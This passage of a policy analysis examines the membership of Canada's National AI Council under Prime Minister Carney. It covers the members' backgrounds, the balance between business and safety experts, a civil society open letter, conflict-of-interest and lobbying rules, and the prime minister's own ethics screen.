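Before he joined Carney's office, Pitfield led the Liberal Party's digital strategy in the 2015 election and founded Data Sciences, a company that has provided the party with campaign technology. This kind of work combines voter lists with what volunteers learn on doorsteps to estimate whom each person might support.

In a hypothetical district of 50,000 voters, 5,000 are undecided, and volunteers have time to speak to 4,000 people. If they choose doors at random, they will meet about 400 undecided voters. If the party's data lets them pick a group in which 40% are undecided, they will meet 1,600. AI can make estimates of who is undecided more accurate and write a different message for each voter at almost no cost.

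The council's mandate includes protecting Canadian democracy, and Pitfield probably knows these methods better than any other member. He can explain which uses of AI would help a campaign and which are mostly sales talk. But a strict limit on how parties use voters' data would also restrict the party he has worked for. Such a limit would be a substantial change, because Canada's main federal privacy laws have traditionally not applied to political parties.

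### Thomas and national security

Thomas was national security and intelligence adviser from January 2022 to January 2024. Before that, she was the senior public servant at the defence department and led the Canadian Coast Guard. Unlike Pitfield, a political aide, she was a career public servant.

The adviser brings together what the spy agencies and other departments know, decides what the prime minister needs to see and helps coordinate a response. The adviser does not run the agencies, which have their own heads. A Government of Canada (2026) organisation chart places the post in the Privy Council Office, so Thomas already knows the office that will staff the council's meetings.

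Coordination matters because one department may see only part of a threat. Suppose the government's cyber security agency detects an attempt to copy a Canadian AI company's files, the intelligence service has heard that a foreign state is trying to recruit the company's engineers, and the industry department is about to give the company a grant. Each fact might look manageable by itself, but together they would be a reason for Ottawa to make better security a condition of the grant. The adviser is one of the few people who may see all three.

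Thomas is better known for her work on foreign interference than for any position on AI. She testified about it to parliamentary committees and the public inquiry into interference in Canadian elections. In 2023 she told members of Parliament that foreign attempts to interfere in the 2019 and 2021 elections had not affected the outcome. Since then, AI has made it much cheaper to produce fake recordings and run large numbers of false accounts, so her experience is relevant to the council's work on democracy.

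She could also bring security questions into discussions that might otherwise be about money. Before Ottawa supports a data centre, for example, she could ask who supplies its equipment, who can enter the building and what would happen if a foreign government ordered a supplier to stop maintaining the equipment. But her knowledge is limited because she left the post almost three years before joining the council, and AI systems have become far more capable of cyberattacks since then. The government has not said whether members will have access to classified information.

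### Useful advice and independent advice

The three could help the council in different ways:

| Member | What they could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pichette | Change how federal departments buy and use AI | Answers to a minister and has promised to stay out of decisions on Cohere |
| Pitfield | Raise a subject with Carney's circle and vote on AI bills | Has no department or budget |
| Thomas | Identify security risks and explain how government handles them | Holds no office and may not see recent intelligence |

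Advisers from outside government often recommend policies without knowing who would have to carry them out. Suppose Bengio asks for a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents involving AI agents. A law could take years, but with Lightbound's approval, Pichette might be able to put the requirement into new federal contracts much sooner. Thomas could advise on which agency should receive the reports, and Pitfield could warn the others if Carney's staff were likely to object. The rule would cover only companies that sell to the government, but officials would learn whether it worked before Parliament applied it to other companies.

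But Pichette and Pitfield may find it hard to judge the government's work. If the council concluded that public services were adopting AI too slowly, it would partly be criticising Pichette's agency. If it found a serious mistake in AI for All, Pitfield might have to criticise his own earlier advice. Other members could also be less frank in front of someone who may speak to Carney afterwards.

The opposition already doubts Pichette's independence from the Liberals. Leslyn Lewis, who speaks for the Conservatives on AI, called him a "well-connected Liberal executive" in a party statement. Pichette spoke on a panel about the economy at the Liberal convention in April 2026, but this is weak evidence of party loyalty because experts often speak at such events. Pitfield's political ties are far stronger. Carney can no longer dismiss him, but the two men's relationship did not end when Pitfield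 changed jobs.

Carney also does not need the council in order to hear from either man. Pichette can reach him through Lightbound, and Pitfield can presumably still contact him directly. Their presence is more useful to the researchers and investors, who can find out what the government is able to do before they recommend it. The council could keep that benefit and still have the other members meet without the two officials to review the strategy or Pichette's agency. Thomas could attend those meetings too, since she has no federal job to protect and did not work for Carney when he was preparing AI for All.

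## How the balance looks, and who has no seat

Any count of business leaders and researchers on the council depends on how we label its members. In the first news reports, Hemmadi described Sanja Fidler as the chief executive of Veeda AI, Riehl as a former Nvidia lab leader, and The Canadian Press' *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory* (2026) as a University of Toronto professor. All three are correct, but the first two would make her a business leader and the last a researcher.

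### Three ways to count

The table below applies three rules to the same 13 people:

- Main post: each member counts once, by the job that seems to take up most of their time.
- Every role: members count once in each group where they currently have a job or run a business or fund. This leaves out board seats, because the government has not published a list of them.
- Published work: each member counts once, by the main subject of their books, papers and policy submissions since 2021.

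| Group | Main post | Every role | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and governance | 2: Bengio, Hadfield | 2: Bengio, Hadfield | 2: Bengio, Hadfield |
| Other research and research institutes | 2: Agrawal, Pisano | 3: Agrawal, Fidler, Pisano | 1: Fidler |
| Investment and finance | 3: Graham, Jacobs, Vachon | 5: Agrawal, Graham, Jacobs, Pisano, Vachon | 1: Pichette |
| Other business | 3: Fidler, Lamarre, Zatlyn | 4: Fidler, Hadfield, Lamarre, Zatlyn | 2: Agrawal, Lamarre |
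| Government | 2: Pichette, Pitfield | 2: Pichette, Pitfield | 0 |
| None known | 1: Thomas | 1: Thomas | 7: Graham, Jacobs, Pisano, Pitfield, Thomas, Vachon, Zatlyn |
| Total | 13 | 17 | 13 |

Ajay Agrawal's category depends the most on how members are classified. His main post puts him with the researchers, since ISED listed him as a professor when he joined the AI Strategy Task Force, but he also co-founded an investment firm, and his books are about how companies use AI. Fidler runs a business and still has her university post, but her papers are about computer vision.

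Valérie Pisano counts as an investor under "every role" only because her institute, Mila, is launching a venture fund. This is the most debatable entry in the table, since she does not appear to choose the fund's companies herself. Patrick Pichette counts as a government official based on his current job, which he took in September 2026. Before that, he would have counted as an investor. His main recent publication is his advice to the task force about data centres, pension funds and national champions.

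The number of investors therefore ranges from one to five, or 8% to 38% of the council. The number of specialists in AI safety and governance stays at two, or 15%. That number depends partly on the 2021 cut-off, because over his whole career Yoshua Bengio has published far more on deep learning than on safety. Without him, Gillian Hadfield would be the only specialist. A count of members who have publicly asked AI companies to slow down would include Pisano as well as Bengio, because she signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

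Under every rule, people from investment and other business outnumber the safety and governance specialists. The count is six to two by main post, three to two by published work, and nine to two when every role is included, although the last count puts Hadfield on both sides because she works part-time at Google. Coleman (2026), who writes a personal newsletter, complained in *Canada* that Ottawa had promised independent advice and "delivered a boardroom". That is exaggerated if we go by main posts, since business and finance have just under half of the seats, but it is closer to the truth if we count every role.

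None of the 13 appears to work for a union, an Indigenous organisation, a disability group or a youth group. Mila and Bengio's LawZero are non-profits, so two members would count as civil society under a loose definition. But both organisations exist to do research, and neither claims to speak for people affected by AI.

The gap does not seem to result from who happened to accept an invitation. In the release, the Prime Minister promised "thinkers, builders, researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, public servants, and international experts". A union leader or a disability advocate could qualify as a thinker, but the government did not mention workers or communities among the groups it wanted.

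### Compared with the government's earlier advisers

AI minister Evan Solomon named 26 people to the AI Strategy Task Force in September 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Debow, Pichette and Pineau are among the tech leaders who will help*). The Canadian Press counted 27 members less than two weeks later, and the total eventually reached 28. ISED's *Member biographies* listed 11 people on the smaller Advisory Council on AI in August 2026. The next table compares the National Council with the task force's original 26 members and the Advisory Council's 11, using each member's main post.

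| | The council | AI Strategy Task Force | Advisory Council on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 13 | 26 | 11 |
| All business and finance | 6 (46%) | 14 (54%) | 5 (45%) |
| Investment and finance only | 3 (23%) | 2 (8%) | 0 |
| AI safety and governance | 2 (15%) | 2 (8%) | 1 (9%) |
| Leaders of Indigenous organisations | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Union representatives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also on the council | | Agrawal, Pichette | Bengio, Pisano |

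The 14 business members of the task force include Benjamin Bergen of the Council of Canadian Innovators and Daniel Debow of Build Canada, who both led groups close to the technology industry. The two safety and governance specialists are Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, and Taylor Owen, who directs a centre on media, technology and democracy at McGill University. The two later additions to the task force would not change the balance much. Depending on who they were, people from business and finance would make up 50% to 57% of the members, and those working on safety and governance 7% to 14%.

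By this measure, the council is slightly less dominated by business than the task force, which the law professor Teresa Scassa criticised as skewed towards industry. ISED assigned three task force members to the adoption of AI and three to its commercialisation, and all six came from companies or industry groups.

The council differs more in the kind of business people it has. Almost a quarter of its members come from investment and finance, about three times the share on the task force, while the Advisory Council on AI has no members from that field. Carney also gave safety and governance a larger share of seats than they have on either of the other bodies. These groups are small, though. Each member of the 13-person council accounts for almost eight percentage points, so one different appointment could have halved the share for safety and governance.

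The low figure for the Advisory Council on AI is also a little misleading. In March 2025, the government remade the council with more prominent industry executives and created the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group for researchers (The Logic, 2025). About half of the two bodies' combined members are there to advise on safety.

Carney took two people from the task force and two from the Advisory Council, and the other nine members served on neither. He chose none of the three people who had served on both: Olivier Blais of the AI company Moov AI, Diane Gutiw of the consulting firm CGI, and Natiea Vinson. Vinson is a member of Tk'emlúps te Secwépemc, a First Nation in British Columbia, and chief executive of the First Nations Technology Council. She was the only leader of an Indigenous organisation on either body. Indigenous organisations thus went from one seat on each older body to none on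 the council that advises the prime minister, while unions have had no seat on any of the three.

### The open letter from civil society

In October 2026, a campaign called AI by All, a play on the name of the government's strategy, published *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, an open letter to Carney, Solomon, industry minister Mélanie Joly and the members of the council. The campaigners mainly want permanent seats for civil society, because they believe the government usually consults the public after it has made the important decisions.

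They accept that the members have useful skills, such as running organisations, raising money and managing changes in technology. But they argue that the council will also discuss democracy, employment, public services and culture, so it needs people who know the history of social policy, the psychological effects of technology on young people, the environmental costs of AI and how inequality becomes permanent. They write that this knowledge "is not yet at the table".

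AI by All also published a 16-page analysis, *Who's at the Table?*, that sorts the members by sector and perspective. The campaigners found strong representation of government, universities, finance, technology, AI research and consulting, but no clearly designated seat for civil society or community organisations. They add that the government's announcement did not identify seats for Indigenous Peoples, labour, disability communities, young people or "equity-seeking" communities, a Canadian term for groups that face discrimination.

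Their finding agrees with the counts above, but apart from Pichette's ex officio seat, the council has no "designated" seats for anyone, including investors and safety researchers. The campaigners would have a weaker case if Carney had still chosen a former union leader or a disability rights lawyer, but he did not, so the lack of reserved seats has a visible effect on the membership.

The letter makes two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first, about knowledge, is that people who work with affected communities notice problems that others miss. The second, about representation, is that governing AI involves choices about values and rights, so the people who have to live with those choices should help make them.

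The argument about knowledge is easier to defend. The campaigners link to a study by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, on automated decisions in Canada's immigration and refugee system. Suppose Pichette's agency wanted to buy software that sorts visa applications into simple and difficult cases. Bengio could explain how the software might fail, and Eric Lamarre how to redesign the office's work. A lawyer who represents refugees might know that applicants from some countries often lack birth certificates, so the software would mark honest people as suspicious. The council could learn this from an outside witness only if someone thought to invite one.

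Representation is a harder question. Carney could reply that Canadians already elect members of Parliament to represent them, and that he appointed the council for its expertise. Charities and rights groups are not elected, and no single organisation can speak for every disabled or young Canadian. The campaigners could answer that nobody elected the investors either. Even if the investors sit only as experts, they bring their industry's concerns to the council, and no member has the job of raising the concerns of workers or tenants.

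The letter also criticises the government's record, citing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was part of Bill C-27 and never became law, and the 30-day consultation of autumn 2025. BetaKit reported that the consultation received more than 11,000 submissions, and Solomon said he continued to meet groups such as environmentalists and young people afterwards. This weakens any claim that the government heard only from industry. But unlike someone who sends in one of thousands of submissions, a council member can respond to the other members and ask what happened to earlier advice.

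#### What the campaigners want

Their first demand treats Indigenous participation separately from that of other groups. They want Ottawa to design it with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments and organisations, on a nation-to-nation basis. They cite section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982, which recognises Aboriginal and treaty rights, and the federal law on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. To meet this demand, Carney would have to let Indigenous governments help decide how they take part, and appointing Vinson would not be enough on its own.

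This could affect the council's work on sovereign AI infrastructure. Ottawa would probably consider health records sovereign if a Canadian company stored them in a Canadian data centre. A First Nation might still object if it had no say in who could use its members' records to train an AI system. Nobody on the council appears to specialise in First Nations' control over data, which is a different goal from Canadian control.

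Alongside that process, the campaigners want the council to include civil society, labour, disability communities, equity-seeking groups, young people, non-profits, independent media, human rights organisations and groups that work directly with affected communities. Adding one seat for each of these nine, and one each for First Nations, Inuit and Métis, would expand the council from 13 members to 25.

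A body of twenty-five people is possible, since the task force had more, but the task force's members mostly consulted their own networks and submitted separate recommendations. Twenty-five people would find it much harder to discuss a problem together. The number could be smaller because the categories overlap. Someone who runs a disability rights organisation, for example, would cover at least three. Four or five careful appointments could fill most of the gaps, although some groups would still have to accept someone else speaking for them.

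It is hard to tell how much support the letter has. The counter on the campaign's website showed no signatures on 14 October, but the letter links to an article from 12 October, so the letter had probably been online for two days at most. The campaigners describe the signatories as civil society organisations, academics, researchers and community leaders, but their names do not appear to be public.

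Other criticism of the council's membership has been scattered. The Conservatives seem to have focused more on Pichette's ties to Cohere than on groups missing from the council. Canadian Manufacturing's *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers demands a seat on government’s* reported that the machinists' union wanted a place on an older body, the Advisory Council on AI, where it hoped to present recommendations from focus groups of members worried about automation. ISED's August 2026 list of that council's members still had no union representative.

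### Whether the labour and culture councils fill the gap

The government does not appear to have answered the open letter publicly. It could reply that unions and artists already have their own advisory councils, where they can discuss their concerns in more detail than they could among 13 people with other interests.

Unions hold a strong majority on the AI and Labour Advisory Council. Its members are Solomon, secretary of state for labour John Zerucelli, Senator Hassan Yussuff and representatives from 12 unions, according to CUPE, one of the 12. The government does not seem to have published a full list. Before creating the council, Solomon met more than a dozen unions, including Unifor and Teamsters Canada, BetaKit reported.

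Twelve people sit on the AI and Culture Advisory Council, according to Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council on Artificial* (2026). Cole (2026), in *Feds establish AI advisory council for culture*, gave the number as 14, possibly because that total includes the two ministers who convened it. The 12 can be grouped roughly as follows:

| Group | Members | Organisations |
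|---|---|---|
| Creators, publishers and cultural workers | 6 | Directors Guild of Canada, the book publishers' association ANEL, the media producers' association IMPACT, Compétence Culture, Music Publishers Canada, and a consortium of minority-language community media |
| Universities and research institutes | 3 | University of Ottawa, Toronto Metropolitan University, Amii |
| Technology and games companies | 2 | Ubisoft La Forge, Musical AI |
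| Indigenous organisations | 1 | First Nations Information Governance Centre |

Canadian Heritage listed an organisation beside the name of each culture council member, while the prime minister's release gave only the names of its 13 members. The ministers apparently wanted the culture council to represent parts of the cultural sector, and its membership will rotate so that others get a turn. The campaigners behind the open letter are asking Carney for something similar.

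These bodies address part of the criticism. Unions have 12 seats on the labour council, far more than they could expect on a general one, and they meet Solomon in person. Carney's office promised that he would help set his own council's agenda, but it did not say how often he would attend. On questions that Solomon can settle alone, union leaders may well have better access to him than Bengio or Jordan Jacobs does.

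Many of their requests go beyond his ministry, however. CUPE wants employers to notify and consult unions before they introduce AI, and to negotiate over its effects on jobs. It wants a ban on facial and emotion recognition at work, and it hopes to get stronger privacy protection through Bill C-36, the government's bill on privacy and consumer data. It also wants better Employment Insurance, a program of the employment department, for people who lose their jobs. Carney said he would give particular attention to subjects where departments' mandates overlap, and this is one of them, but the council he will discuss them with has no union member.

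If Carney asked his council how to speed up the use of AI in banks and ports, which are both under federal labour law, the members might recommend a subsidy for companies that automate quickly. The labour council might want those companies to consult their unions first, which could take three months. Carney would hear the case for the subsidy from the members themselves, but he would probably hear the case for consultation from Solomon, who is also responsible for delivering the strategy that the subsidy is meant to support. Solomon might present the unions' view fairly, but he would have a reason to play down an objection that slowed his own work.

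The labour and culture councils also started late. In the spring of 2026, Solomon said the coming strategy would take account of workers through the labour council, according to BetaKit. On 7 October, four months after the strategy came out, CUPE described that council's first meeting as recent. The culture council first met on 19 November. Solomon had talked to unions earlier, and the government had held a summit on culture in March, so neither group was ignored. But the two councils can influence only how the government carries out and changes the strategy, and Carney's council advises him on that too.

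The government's treatment of safety researchers makes the reply that a separate council is enough less convincing. They have a specialist body, the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, but Carney still gave its chair, Bengio, a seat on the council. Bengio and Pisano also link the council to the Advisory Council on AI, and ISED promised that the new council would build on the work of both older bodies. The labour and culture councils share no known members with Carney's, and ISED made no similar promise about them.

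Carney could link unions and artists to the council without starting again by letting the labour and culture councils each choose one member to sit ex officio, as Pichette already does. This would bring the total to 15. It would do little for disability groups and young people, who do not appear to have federal AI councils of their own, and it would not satisfy the demand for a nation-to-nation process with Indigenous governments.

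## Conflicts of interest and the rules that apply

A conflict of interest exists when someone with a public role could use it to benefit themselves, or people and organisations close to them, even if they have done nothing wrong. Most of the council's present members have an interest in some of its advice, as a union leader would if one were appointed.

A member with a direct financial stake makes money personally if a policy goes ahead. Jordan Jacobs, who co-founded a venture firm, is an example. An employer's stake is less personal, since CPP Investments could gain from a decision while John Graham's pay stayed the same. A grant to an institution pays for staff, equipment and sometimes the member's own job, though the member can't take the money home. Valérie Pisano's Mila and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero both depend partly on federal money.

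Private donations to researchers can raise similar questions. The United Nations has acknowledged conflicts of interest on its AI panel, according to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). The panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed.

### Whom the Conflict of Interest Act covers

The main federal rules are in the *Conflict of Interest Act* (2006). It applies to "public office holders", who include ministers, their staff and advisers, and most people appointed by cabinet. They may not take part in an official decision that gives them an opportunity to further their private interests, use inside information for private gain, or use their position to influence someone else's decision for that purpose.

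The Conflict of Interest Act can apply to an adviser to the prime minister, paid or unpaid, but only if the adviser has a position in his office, which is part of the Act's definition of a "ministerial adviser". The council's support team works in the Privy Council Office, not the prime minister's political office, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the members have positions in either.

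A looser reading is possible, since the Ethics Commissioner, who enforces the Act, once described ministerial staff to MPs as people "the minister hires to advise him", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. But Carney does not seem to have hired the council's members, and applying this reading would be impractical. Ministerial advisers face the Act's strictest rules, which generally prohibit outside jobs and running a business, so Jacobs and Graham could hardly have accepted seats.

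Cabinet could also have brought the members under the Act by appointing them through a formal order. The Prime Minister announced their names, but no such order appears to be public. If one exists, part-time members without a salary would have to avoid conflicts but would not have to sell any investments.

The Act therefore probably does not cover most of the 13 in their work for the council. Patrick Pichette is almost certainly an exception because he runs a federal agency, which would explain his blind trust. Thomas Pitfield must follow the Senate's own ethics code, and the Act still restricts what he can do as a former political aide.

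The Act's penalties are weak even for the people it covers. The maximum fine is $500, and it applies mainly to failures to report or disclose. Guy Giorno, a former prime minister's chief of staff, complained to MPs that officials could "get away with breaking the 40 most important rules". His remark appears in the Government of Canada's *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2025), a set of briefing documents for a parliamentary hearing.

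### When advice becomes lobbying

Canada's *Lobbying Act* (2008) covers people paid to influence federal decisions. Consultants must register when they lobby for a client, and companies must register if their employees do enough lobbying.

If Jacobs gives Carney his own opinion on subsidies as an unpaid member of the council, he is probably not lobbying. If he asks Carney on behalf of his firm, Radical Ventures, to give Cohere more money, he is lobbying, even if they are standing outside a council meeting, and Radical may have to register. The two conversations could sound almost identical, because Jacobs believes that what is good for companies like Cohere is good for Canada.

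Lobbyists may also target the members. The Lobbying Act defines "public office holder" more broadly than the Conflict of Interest Act does, and includes people a minister appoints to a body. On that reading, a consultant paid by a data centre company to persuade Bengio would have to register.

Lobbyists must also file monthly reports of their arranged conversations with "designated" office holders, who include ministers, their staff, the heads of departments and, since 2010, senators. The public registry would therefore normally show a lobbyist's meeting with Pitfield about a subsidy, but it might not show a dinner with Louis Vachon about the same subsidy.

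### Disclosure, recusal and confidentiality

No published rule appears to require the council's members to disclose their holdings, withdraw from a discussion when they have a conflict of interest, or keep what they hear confidential. Members may have signed agreements that the government has not released.

The Advisory Council on AI, which serves the industry minister, has public conflict-of-interest rules. Under ISED's terms of reference, individual members may not represent their companies or use their positions for anyone's gain. Ex officio members may speak for their organisations but may not seek a benefit for them. All members must avoid real, potential and apparent conflicts, and the minutes must record each recusal.

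An apparent conflict is one that a reasonable outsider would suspect, even if the member could not actually benefit. The council's rules cover apparent conflicts and the Conflict of Interest Act does not, so on paper the industry minister's unpaid advisers have to meet a stricter standard than the prime minister. But their terms of reference do not mention confidentiality or a register of members' holdings, and ISED publishes summaries of meetings rather than minutes, so outsiders cannot easily check whether members with a conflict left the room.

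Confidentiality matters because investors could profit from early news of a subsidy. An investor who learned in February that Ottawa would announce a subsidy in March could buy shares in a start-up before their price rose. The Conflict of Interest Act would forbid a public office holder to do that, but it probably does not apply to the investors on the council.

### A subsidy for computing power

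Suppose Carney asks the council whether Ottawa should pay half of what Canadian AI companies spend on computing power in Canadian data centres. The question is realistic because the 2024 federal budget included $2.4 billion for computing infrastructure, AI adoption programs and a safety institute, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025).

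| Member | Kind of interest | How the subsidy could help |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal | Direct | His firm, Intrepid, may own shares in companies that qualify |
| Fidler | Direct | Her company, Veeda, needs a lot of computing power |
| Jacobs | Direct | Radical has invested in Cohere, Waabi and Veeda |
| Pichette | Direct, but in a blind trust | His former firm, Inovia, has invested in Cohere |
| Vachon | Direct, if he is still a director of BCE | BCE's subsidiary Bell has AI data centres |
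| Zatlyn | Direct | Cloudflare rents out computing power and could gain if American suppliers qualify |
| Graham | Employer | CPP Investments has put money into Radical's funds and CoreWeave |
| Hadfield | Employer | Google could gain if American suppliers qualify |
| Lamarre | Employer | McKinsey could advise companies that apply |
| Bengio | Institution | LawZero could save money if non-profits qualify |
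| Pisano | Institution | Start-ups backed by Mila's venture fund could qualify |
| Pitfield | None known | |
| Thomas | None known | |

Eric Lamarre may also have a direct stake. *They Put the Foxes on the AI Council and Called It Independent* (Coleman, 2026) repeats a claim from a video that Lamarre sits on the board of Coveo, an AI company that has received $15 million in public money. Coleman does not appear to have checked the claim.

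Several of these companies already deal with the federal government on AI. In September 2026, Bell, Cohere and Google were among 23 signatories of a federal pledge that data centres would not raise power prices or waste water, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*.

Eleven of the 13 members could therefore gain in some way, but by very different amounts. If a company received $50 million and its value rose by the same amount, a venture fund that owned 20% of it would gain $10 million. The venture firm's partners would keep a fifth of that, or $2 million, and share it among a handful of people. A pension fund that had supplied a tenth of the venture fund's money would get $800,000 of the rest. For the Canada Pension Plan, that would be about four cents for each of its 22 million contributors and beneficiaries.

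Some members could also lose out. Mila and LawZero might get less if the money came out of the research budget, and Cloudflare's competitors would become cheaper if only Canadian-owned suppliers qualified.

Even if the Conflict of Interest Act applied to all 13 members, it might not require any of them to leave the discussion. The Act's definition of a private interest excludes an interest in a matter "of general application", or one that affects someone as part of a broad class. A subsidy open to every Canadian AI company could well fall under that exclusion, but a payment to Cohere alone would not. Cohere would probably still receive a large share of a general subsidy because it uses far more computing power than most start-ups, so a member who wanted to help Cohere would have a legal reason to recommend the general subsidy.

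### The prime minister's own screen

Carney, who will receive the council's advice, has conflicts too. Before entering politics, he chaired Brookfield Asset Management, a large investment company, and sat on the board of the payments company Stripe. As prime minister, he put his assets, including holdings in about 570 companies, into a blind trust. He and the Ethics Commissioner also agreed on a conflict screen that keeps him out of decisions involving 103 companies.

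The screen exists because Carney still knows what he put into his blind trust. Michael Barrett, a Conservative MP, also argued that Carney's future payments from Brookfield depend on the company's results and that the trustee cannot simply sell them. Barrett raised this with Carney's chief of staff, Marc-André Blanchard, in November 2025 (House of Commons, *Evidence*, 2025).

The Government of Canada's briefing documents explain how officials decide whether a matter must be kept from Carney:

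1. If one of the screened companies is dealing directly with the government, for example by bidding for a contract, the screen applies automatically.
2. Otherwise, officials ask whether the matter affects a screened company's interests. If it does not, Carney can take part.
3. If it does, they ask whether the matter is of general application or affects a broad class. Carney can usually take part in these matters too, unless a company in a broad class would benefit disproportionately.
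4. In the remaining cases, officials ask whether there is a direct link between Carney's involvement and the company's opportunity to gain. If there is, the screen applies.

The Privy Council Office makes a recommendation, the head of the public service decides, and Carney's chief of staff must agree. Officials then mark the documents so that nobody shows them to Carney, and another minister takes over.

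By November 2025 they had considered 13 cases and applied the screen in six. Four of the six were still secret, because Carney is not allowed to know about a matter until the decision is final and public. In June 2026, *Carney abstained from at least 17 government deliberations* (Osman, 2026) summarised a Toronto Star report on later cases, including the national nuclear energy strategy and $3.1 billion for the federal housing agency. The true number of abstentions may be higher, since the government does not disclose every case.

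In Unpublished's *Carney defends minister's connection to rail project as Tories call for investigation*, Duff Conacher, a campaigner for stricter ethics rules, objects that loyalists such as ministers' own chiefs of staff run these screens and that there is no public record of recusals. Blanchard answers the complaint about loyalists by saying that an outsider would not know what was about to reach the prime minister's desk. That is a fair point about who should run the screen, but it is not a reason to make the public wait for a newspaper to count the abstentions.

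#### Could the screen affect data centres?

Officials pay special attention to six sectors: real estate and infrastructure, mortgage insurance, airlines, nuclear power, renewable energy and credit cards. Data centres are not on the list, but they need land and a great deal of electricity, and Brookfield invests in both. The answer would depend on what Carney asked the council:

| Question | Would the screen apply? |
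|---|---|
| Should Ottawa subsidise computing power for all Canadian AI companies? | Probably not, unless a screened company would gain much more than others |
| Should Ottawa pay Brookfield to build a data centre? | Yes, automatically |
| Should Ottawa subsidise data centres so large that only five companies could build them? | Probably, if Brookfield was one of the five |
| Should Ottawa help pay for nuclear or hydroelectric plants to power data centres? | Quite possibly, and officials would have to check |

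The case with five companies resembles a real dispute. Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked Blanchard why officials had not applied the screen to new tax credits for small nuclear plants. He named five companies in that market, including Westinghouse, which Brookfield part-owns. Under the officials' guidance, a small group is not a broad class. Blanchard replied that the head of the public service considered the credits a measure of general application. If officials took the same view of a tax credit for data centres, Carney could discuss it with the council even if Brookfield was likely to claim it.

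Brookfield's business in Canada is also growing. *Brookfield's new CEO flexes the firm's soft power* (Balakrishnan, 2026) describes the firm's $50 billion bet on the country through its Maple Fund. The screen covers Brookfield itself and the subsidiaries Carney knew about when he set up his blind trust, so it might not cover a data centre company that Brookfield bought later.

The council creates a further difficulty because officials designed the screen mainly for documents and planned meetings. The Privy Council Office, which supports the council and runs the screen, can keep a forbidden subject off the agenda but cannot stop a member from mentioning a Brookfield project during a conversation about electricity. Carney would then have to leave, and the members would lose the direct access to him that distinguishes their council from the older ones.

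### Between exclusion and trust

People who know what AI computing power costs have usually bought it, sold it or invested in companies that need it. If Carney excluded everyone who could gain from the subsidy, only Pitfield and Jody Thomas would remain, and neither is known for running an AI company or laboratory. Blanchard defended Carney on similar grounds, telling MPs that Canadians elected him because of his business experience. One purpose of the Conflict of Interest Act is to encourage experienced people to accept public office.

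This is a good reason to listen to people with interests, but they don't all need to help write the recommendation. Jacobs and Sanja Fidler could explain what chips cost and where young companies struggle to get them, answer questions, and then leave. If the six members with direct stakes did this, seven would remain to write it, or six if Lamarre has a stake in Coveo. Bengio, Graham, Gillian Hadfield and Pisano could stay if the other members knew about their employers and grants.

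For that to work, the members would have to disclose their interests. A public register could list each person's employers, board seats, main investments and large grants, with values in broad ranges. It would show whether Vachon is still a director of BCE and whether Lamarre is on Coveo's board. Members would lose some privacy, and a few might refuse to serve. But a register alone would not be enough, because Carney could know that Jacobs has invested in Cohere and still not know how much to discount his advice.

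Cabinet could also appoint the members formally, which would make them ordinary public office holders. They could keep their jobs, but the law would forbid them to use inside information for private gain, and the Ethics Commissioner could investigate them. The exception for matters of general application would still apply. A House of Commons committee made 20 recommendations for strengthening the Act in April 2026. Most are unlikely to become law, according to *An ethics report just called on Mark Carney to sell his investments* (Lévesque, 2026).

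Carney can set rules for his council without a new law. He could adopt the conflict rules of the Advisory Council on AI, including the ban on apparent conflicts, and publish the name of every member who leaves a discussion.

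## Whether the membership predicts policy

Whether an advisory council's membership predicts policy could depend on why the government chose those members. It may choose people who already agree with it, in which case the membership reflects its plans. It may choose people it wants to learn from, who then influence later decisions. Or it may want their reputations to lend credibility to decisions that ministers and officials make elsewhere.

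These readings lead to different predictions. If the membership is a signal, policy after October 2026 should look much like policy before it. If the members have influence, policy should change, especially where a member holds an unusual view and the government had no plan. If Carney mainly wanted their reputations, ministers should mention the council when they defend decisions, but Yoshua Bengio, its best-known critic of the AI industry, should have little effect on those decisions.

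If Ottawa gives AI companies more help next year, as Jordan Jacobs would like, he may have persuaded Carney, or Carney may have picked him because they already agreed. A match between a member's opinion and a policy isn't enough to show which happened, and the order of events is a better guide.

### What studies of other committees found

No study seems to have tested whether the mix of Canada's AI advisers predicts policy. Some of the best evidence comes from the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote in public on drugs and medical devices, so researchers can compare those votes with the members' interests and with the agency's decisions.

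In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied 1,379 committee members who voted between 1997 and 2011. At an average meeting, about 13% of members had a financial tie to the company whose product was under review. Members tied only to that company had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour as members without ties, and those who sat on its advisory board had about five times the odds. At those odds, if half of the members without ties voted yes, 60% of the first group and 83% of the second would too.

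Individual votes therefore depend partly on who the members are, but results depend less on membership. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 FDA meetings in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (2006). They found only a weak link between financial conflicts of interest and votes, and removing every member with a conflict would not have changed the outcome of any meeting.

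Officials can also reject a committee's advice. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) found that the US FDA went against its advisory committees about 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015, usually by being stricter. The 78% agreement rate overstates the committees' influence, because officials saw the same evidence and might have reached the same conclusion alone.

Carney's council differs from the FDA's committees in ways that make these findings hard to apply. The FDA asks its committees narrow questions and publishes their votes. Conflicts of interest are also much less common on those committees, whereas 11 of the council's 13 members could gain from a subsidy for computing power. Removing those members could easily change the council's advice on the subsidy, though not necessarily Carney's decision.

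### What AI for All pays for

Carney launched the AI for All strategy on 4 June 2026, four months before he named the council. The council's advice therefore could not have shaped the strategy, which shows what the government wanted beforehand.

The usual figure for its spending comes from BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*. The new amounts that ISED lists in the strategy add up to $2.36 billion:

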